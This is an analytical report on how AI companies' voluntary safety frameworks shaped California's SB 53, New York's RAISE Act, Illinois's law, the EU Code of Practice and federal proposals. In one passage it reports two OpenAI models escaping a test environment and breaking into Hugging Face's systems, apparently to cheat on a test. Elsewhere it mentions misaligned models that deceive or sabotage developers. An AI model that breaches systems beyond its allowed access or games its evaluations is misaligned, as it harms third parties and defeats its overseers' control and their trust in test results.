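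### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under the new rule came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold, but treated it that way because it couldn't rule it out.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance framework. At "High", the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and might, for example, deceive them or sabotage their work. OpenAI had promised to have these safeguards in place before using a model rated "High" for cyberattacks internally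 on a large scale. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had gone ahead without them.

OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined "High" cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. OpenAI had no definitive test for this autonomy, but it judged from indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

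The idea behind OpenAI's reading is sensible, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to cause harm against its developer's wishes. But the clause that set out the requirement did not include the condition about autonomy. OpenAI could have added it before the release and published a justification, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it explained its intention only when the model came out, which left it open to the charge that it had changed its commitment to fit the model.

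SB 53 does not make clear whether an ambiguous clause should be read in the company's favor. The law excuses a false statement about compliance if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it contains no such excuse for failing to comply. If a court read the clause as the Midas Project did, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it sincerely believed it had complied, although its good faith might reduce the penalty. American courts often interpret unclear wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and judges may be reluctant to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule.

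The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding has become public, so the case has set no precedent. But it showed that outsiders can use a framework to challenge a release, which was much harder when a broken promise had no legal consequence. It also showed companies the risk of writing specific clauses, since the Midas Project would have had little basis for its challenge if OpenAI had promised only to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

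The compliance framework OpenAI published less than four months after the release does not contain the disputed requirement. OpenAI may have left it out to limit its legal exposure. But it may also have wanted a short public document for California and the EU, and Anthropic had separated its own documents before the dispute began.

In July 2026, after a serious security incident, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the company's technology had already reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold depends on judgements such as whether a model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" by itself, so people who agree about what happened in one incident can still disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. OpenAI announced in September that its model Astra had reached it.

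The legal consequences here also depend on which document is binding. OpenAI's compliance framework used the same description for the top cyber tier but did not require the company to halt development. If only that framework is binding, California could penalise OpenAI for releasing a model with unacceptable risk, but probably not for continuing to develop one.

### Promises outside the compliance framework

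A company can still face legal trouble over its voluntary framework. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. If a company claimed in its voluntary framework to have a safeguard that did not exist, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A broken promise is harder to penalise under this rule, because the company may have meant to keep the promise when it made it.

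CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC began its inquiry that summer and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The commission said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models. Neither inquiry has produced a public finding that a company deceived anyone.

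The inquiries matter because the FTC can act against a deceptive promise whichever document it appears in. If OpenAI told customers that it would apply certain safeguards and did not, it could not defend itself by saying that the promise was in the Preparedness Framework and not in the compliance framework. But the commission could more easily show that a claim on a product page misled consumers than that a clause in a technical policy did, because few consumers read such policies.

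A company can reduce this risk by saying which of its promises are binding. Anthropic, for example, does not present its Frontier Safety Roadmap or its recommendations for the industry as binding on itself. These statements help keep readers from expecting too much, and they also make a deception case difficult, because nobody can easily claim to have relied on a promise that the company said it might not keep. Fear of the FTC can therefore lead to more honest frameworks with fewer firm promises.

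### Would audits or a duty of care make promises more precise?

Yearly audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, are one possible remedy for vague promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, the auditor must be competent, follow generally accepted auditing standards and check whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks. Another possible remedy is a duty to take reasonable care, which would apply whatever a company had promised. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, contained such a duty.

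Specific and vague promises have different effects when the law makes companies keep them. Suppose two developers both wait five months between tests of a dangerous model. If one had promised to test every three months and the other had promised to test regularly, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

| Legal rule | Developer that promised tests every three months | Developer that promised regular tests |
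|---|---|---|
| Follow your own framework | Breaks the law | Probably doesn't |
| The same rule, with a compliance audit | Breaks the law and is more likely to be caught | Probably doesn't |
| Duty of reasonable care | Breaks the law if five months was unreasonably long | Breaks the law if five months was unreasonably long |

An audit of this kind makes a broken promise easier to detect, which is an improvement when most of the evidence is inside the company. But if the auditor only compares the company's conduct with its own framework, the audit also makes precise promises riskier for the company. AI companies could cut their commitments before 2028, as several internet platforms did before the audits under Europe's disinformation code.

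Auditors might counteract this if they refused to approve wording they could not test. An auditor can't easily say whether a company has "sufficiently" reduced a risk unless the company explains what would be sufficient. The auditor could press the company for a definition, or report that compliance was impossible to judge. But until there are accepted standards for testing dangerous abilities, AI auditors may give no opinion, as the derivatives dealers' auditors did in the 1990s.

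The wording of the law can help officials challenge vague frameworks. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's law requires only a description of their approach. If officials enforce the requirement for detail, a vague framework could break the law. The EU's Code goes further by calling for signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk, with reasons and safety margins. OpenAI signed the Code and still published no tiers for manipulation, so such a requirement works only if officials are willing to reject inadequate frameworks.

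A duty of reasonable care would address vagueness more directly, because a company could not escape the duty by promising little. Companies would still have some incentive to be vague, because plaintiffs could cite a company's detailed rules against it.

The duty would also be hard to apply. There are only a few frontier developers to compare, and their practices may all be inadequate. Judges would have to decide whether a safeguard was reasonable when experts disagree about how dangerous the model is. A company could spend years in court before learning what the law required, and the case might begin only after a disaster.

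A specialised regulator could set requirements in advance and revise them as knowledge improves. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a step in this direction. Developers would have to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. In a more detailed proposal, Anthropic also discusses licensing the evaluators. The requirements would apply even to developers that had promised little in their own frameworks. Their strength would depend on who set the tests and whether developers could still sell a model that failed.

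## How much of the new AI law did companies' own frameworks supply?

Company frameworks supplied most of the structure of the new state laws. California's legislators required developers to publish the kind of document that leading developers already published, and copied the use of capability thresholds from those documents. They dropped a shutdown requirement, which had little precedent in company frameworks, and a requirement for outside audits, although Anthropic had already promised something similar. Illinois and the European Union kept more of what companies had resisted.

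### Nine instruments compared

CSIS compared nine instruments in an analysis that runs to June 2026. Six are state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic proposed in July 2025.

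Under all nine, developers are to write a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures such as protecting model weights. Anthropic's own policy already had a detailed security standard, so the company proposed requiring less by law than it had promised voluntarily.

The instruments differ more in whom and what they cover. SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. The state laws focus on incidents that cause mass casualties or enormous damage. Under the EU Code, developers must also report a single death, a serious cybersecurity breach or a violation of fundamental rights, with deadlines of two to fifteen days.

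CSIS concludes that the most burdensome bills failed and that more modest ones, close to industry practice, became law. The number of failed bills is weak evidence for this, because only SB 1047 had clearly failed, and it had passed the legislature before Governor Newsom vetoed it. The provisions that legislators removed from other bills are more informative. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models in New York, but the signed text contains no such ban. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

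CSIS suggests that the final text of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. If so, a concession that companies won in California could spread to other states without further lobbying.

### The shutdown requirement

Under SB 1047, before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Supporters wanted developers to be able to stop a model that turned out to be dangerous. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that somebody might switch off. Another objection was that developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered this objection by limiting the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but the provision remained one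 of the most controversial in the bill.

Newsom did not mention it in his veto message. He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models, regardless of how people used them.

The shutdown requirement then disappeared in two steps. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener agreed in July 2025 that SB 53 would only require developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models. By September the bill no longer required even that disclosure. None of the later bills in New York, Illinois or Michigan contains a shutdown requirement, and CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered one.

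Legislators had little company practice to copy for a shutdown requirement. The ability to switch off every copy of a model is not among the elements METR found common to company frameworks. The provision's history therefore can't show whether legislators avoided an untested requirement or gave in to the companies that disliked it.

### Outside audits

Audits are a better test of how much the frameworks supplied, because experts recommended them and at least one company had promised something similar. After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes to advise on a new law. Their June 2025 report favoured outside assessment of models. In July, Wiener agreed to add yearly audits to SB 53, starting in 2030.

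The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough for them to judge. Unlike a simple compliance audit, the second check would have made vague wording riskier.

The committee argued that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. Commenters on a draft of the experts' report had objected that there were few qualified auditors, no agreed standards, and too little access to the models. These objections were fair, and the committee chose the 2030 start to give an auditing industry time to develop.

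Legislators removed the audits in early September. In a second analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

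The public record doesn't show which companies objected to audits in particular. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the industry lobbied mostly in Wiener's office and less in public than it had the year before.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the 5 September amendments. Anthropic (2025) said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It also listed improvements it wanted later, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. It did not list audits, although Anthropic's own policy had since October 2024 promised a yearly outside review of its main procedures.

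New York also dropped an audit requirement. CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required audits, but the requirement met fierce opposition and the signed text omits it. Illinois then passed a law in July 2026 that requires yearly audits. The law also puts duties on the auditors, who can face penalties, and CSIS worries that this could deter independent researchers from auditing.

OpenAI had changed its position by the time of the Illinois law. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law based on state measures, including the Illinois bill, and it now wants every state law to require audits. The Illinois law therefore doesn't necessarily show that legislators overcame industry opposition.

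### Less detail, but a duty to comply

Legislators made other changes to SB 53 between July and September 2025 that got less attention than the removal of the audit requirement. The July column includes the amendments Wiener accepted that month.

| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Describe each topic "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic |
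| Thresholds | Say what the developer will do when a model reaches each one | Describe how it applies safeguards after its assessments |
| A model crosses a threshold for the first time | Report it to the state | No such duty |
| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send the state confidential summaries |
| Obedience to the framework | "Implement" it | "Implement" and "comply with" it |
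| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |

As legislators revised the bill, they made the requirement to follow a framework stricter but specified less about what the framework had to contain. The trade groups thanked legislators for changing the level of detail, which is the clearest written evidence that industry pressure affected the wording.

Other parts of the law came directly from company practice. The committee quoted documents in which Google and OpenAI used thresholds when reporting on their models' dangerous abilities. It called thresholds "ubiquitous" in the field and recommended that the law require them. It also credited the $100 million revenue cutoff to Anthropic's model legislation, published nine days before the hearing.

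The industry didn't get everything it asked for. The trade groups wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the September bill doesn't include this. They also objected to exempting smaller developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful model. Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold, which exempted more developers.

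### How the EU wrote its Code

The EU AI Act states developers' duties broadly and leaves the details to the Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, publishing three drafts and taking comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical measures against risk.

Developers had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, criticised this as privileged access. But it is hard to write workable rules for a handful of companies without talking to them.

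The experts built the safety chapter around a framework with risk tiers and matching safeguards. The Act doesn't require such a framework, but companies had promised one at Seoul in May 2024. CSIS cites a study by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of alignment between the Code and published company frameworks. The experts therefore probably drew on company practice. An individual developer could still match the Code on one measure and fall short on another.

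The list of risks that every signatory had to address narrowed during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The third listed only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Three of these already appeared in many company frameworks.

The sharpest dispute was over outside evaluation. Companies argued that requiring it went beyond the Act, which allows a developer to evaluate its own models. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often while evaluators are scarce.

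The Code went beyond common industry practice in this respect, and also by including manipulation, which OpenAI had just dropped from its own framework. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. New York's legislators dropped a similar restriction. The European version is easier for companies to accept because each signatory uses its own definition of acceptable risk, although EU officials can question it.

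Most leading developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Its refusal suggests that the Code did more than summarize what companies already wanted, but Meta objected to the whole Code, including its rules on copyright.

### What the companies asked for

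In 2025 the leading developers asked for transparency rules or for fewer state rules. Anthropic's model law would have required large developers to publish their frameworks and test results. *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, judged Anthropic's recommendations better for safety than other companies' but said the company "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency".

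OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer quotes Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, as suspecting that the company mainly wanted fewer bills. The September version of SB 53 partly matches the request. It lets state officials accept federal rules in place of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict, but signing the EU Code does not count as compliance.

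By the autumn of 2026 all the large developers had published their own proposals. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. The table compares four of these with the companies' own frameworks. The fifth, Microsoft's, dates from 2023 and calls for licences, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft wants now.

| Company | What it asks of the law | What its own framework says |
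|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal agency that can test models and block or reverse a release | No general promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate |
| OpenAI | Federal testing before release, without a power to block; audits | Halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body that the government supervises; yearly audits | Recommended security levels, which Google may lower if rivals do less |
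| Meta | No review before release; the government gets partly trained models and technical staff | In the 2025 version, withhold "high" risk models and stop development at "critical" |

The companies disagree mainly about who should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, Google and Meta would leave that decision largely to the developer, and under their own frameworks each company makes it itself. Meta objects to a government review, arguing that a delay of even one month could cost America its lead. But Meta's own framework could delay a model by months, so its objection is to delays that someone else controls.

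Google's proposal is the closest to existing practice. A developer would send a certificate to the proposed Federal AI Regulation Organization before releasing a much more capable model. Auditors would at first mainly check whether the company had followed its own process, so a company with an undemanding process could pass.

Under OpenAI's approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", states would pass compatible laws and Congress would turn them into a national standard that overrides state law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that OpenAI's June blueprint would let a developer release its model if federal testers missed their deadline. It also warns that Congress could override the states before the federal system has the tests and trained assessors it needs.

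Anthropic is the exception, because it asks for more from the law than from itself. In June 2026, after dropping its own commitment to pause, it called for the government to have the power to stop everyone. These positions are consistent, since Anthropic objected to stopping alone, but a bill it drafted privately casts some doubt on that call. Politico published the draft in October, after Anthropic had been circulating it among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, and argued that it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder.

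The text of a bill that a company drafts is better evidence of the terms it would accept than an essay about its hopes, though Anthropic may have been drafting what it thought Congress would pass.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. OpenAI said in a LinkedIn post that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

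One possible motive for seeking regulation is to raise rivals' costs. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties would push costs onto smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs as large ones could.

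SB 53 weakens the argument by exempting start-ups from its framework duties. Unless California ended that exemption, the requested rule would burden only large developers such as Anthropic, Google and Meta. It could still help OpenAI compete with them, because OpenAI had already paid for new security measures, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But nobody has published what the same measures would cost the others, and if Google already had them, the rule would give OpenAI no advantage over Google.

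OpenAI's own security failures are a simpler explanation for the request. In July, two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test. A month later, OpenAI paused some work on its model Astra until it had better security. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the post cited "recent incidents" as a reason to update the law. The request also concerned models still in training or testing, like the two that escaped.

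The incident can't explain the whole change, because on 2 June, weeks before the breach, OpenAI had already proposed making SB 53 part of a national standard. It seems to have accepted the law first and asked for specific additions after its models escaped.

A third possibility is that OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation with regulators and investors. OpenAI risked little by making the request, because California's legislative session was due to end ten days later and a substantial amendment had almost no chance of passing in time. Its behaviour in 2027 will be better evidence of its motives. The safety explanation will look stronger if OpenAI lobbies for the same duties once a bill exists and accepts versions that suit its rivals better. If it supports only the measures it has already built, that will suggest it wanted to raise rivals' costs.

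### Capture, borrowing or shared advice

Company frameworks and the new laws may resemble each other because companies captured the legislative process, because legislators borrowed practices they knew were feasible, or because the same experts advised both groups.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as industry turning regulation towards private benefit at the public's expense. They interviewed 17 experts about how this could happen in AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are experts' opinions about what could happen, and the interviews took place before any of the state laws passed.

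Under this definition, a critic must show both that companies changed a bill and that the change left the public worse off. Wei and colleagues require the second part because they accept that industry has a proper role in making policy.

The overlap between EU and California advisers is easy to document. CSIS points to two people who were involved in both places. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then helped write the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report behind SB 53. The overlap has continued with *Trust but Verify (Ziosi, 2026)*, a report on how California should implement its law, whose thirteen authors include Cuéllar and Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair for the Code.

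Connections between experts and companies can make it hard to separate expert advice from industry influence. Anthropic has announced that Cuéllar, who co-led California's expert group, will become its first chief global affairs officer. This doesn't show that he favoured the company while co-leading the group, whose report supported the outside assessment that industry groups resisted.

They become easier to separate one provision at a time.

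| Provision | Where it came from | What happened to it | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Company practice since 2023 | In the three state laws | Borrowing |
| Capability thresholds in SB 53 | Company documents that the committee quoted | Legislators kept them | Borrowing |
| The line of 10^26 operations | President Biden's 2023 order | In the three state laws | Shared source |
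| Shutdown | SB 1047 | Dropped everywhere | Borrowing or industry pressure |
| Audits | SB 1047 and California's expert group | Dropped in California and New York, enacted in Illinois | Industry pressure in the first two |
| Manipulation | The EU's experts | In the Code, in no state law | Expert advice |

Borrowing from companies' frameworks explains the basic form of the laws well, but not why California dropped its audit requirement. A legislator who wanted only feasible rules could have kept the requirement, because audits would not have begun until 2030. Whether dropping it amounts to regulatory capture depends on how useful the audits would have been. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggests that certification achieves little when companies choose their own targets, but California's auditors would have judged whether AI companies' targets were clear.

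The most useful new records would be each company's dated comments on each draft, which would show whether a provision changed before or after the company objected. If company pressure shaped the law, expensive provisions should disappear even when a company already follows them. If lawmakers borrowed from company frameworks, those provisions should stay and only untested ones should disappear. If expert advice was decisive, provisions that experts recommended should survive despite company opposition, as outside evaluation largely did in Europe.

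### The federal proposals of December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first bipartisan federal draft of 2026 on 4 June. It used the same basic elements as the state laws and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combined frameworks, audits and incident reports with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

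Pressure for stricter rules grew after the summer's security incidents. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave strong state laws in place.

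The three proposals before Congress in December meet much of that request. None would override stronger state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The proposals differ most from company practice in letting officials overrule a developer's decision to release a model.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. No company framework contains a comparable set of duties, but several of the SAFE AI Act's ideas resemble what Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for in November.

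Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Until officials had developed their own tests for deciding which models were too dangerous, the companies' thresholds and evaluations would be the most obvious ones to use.
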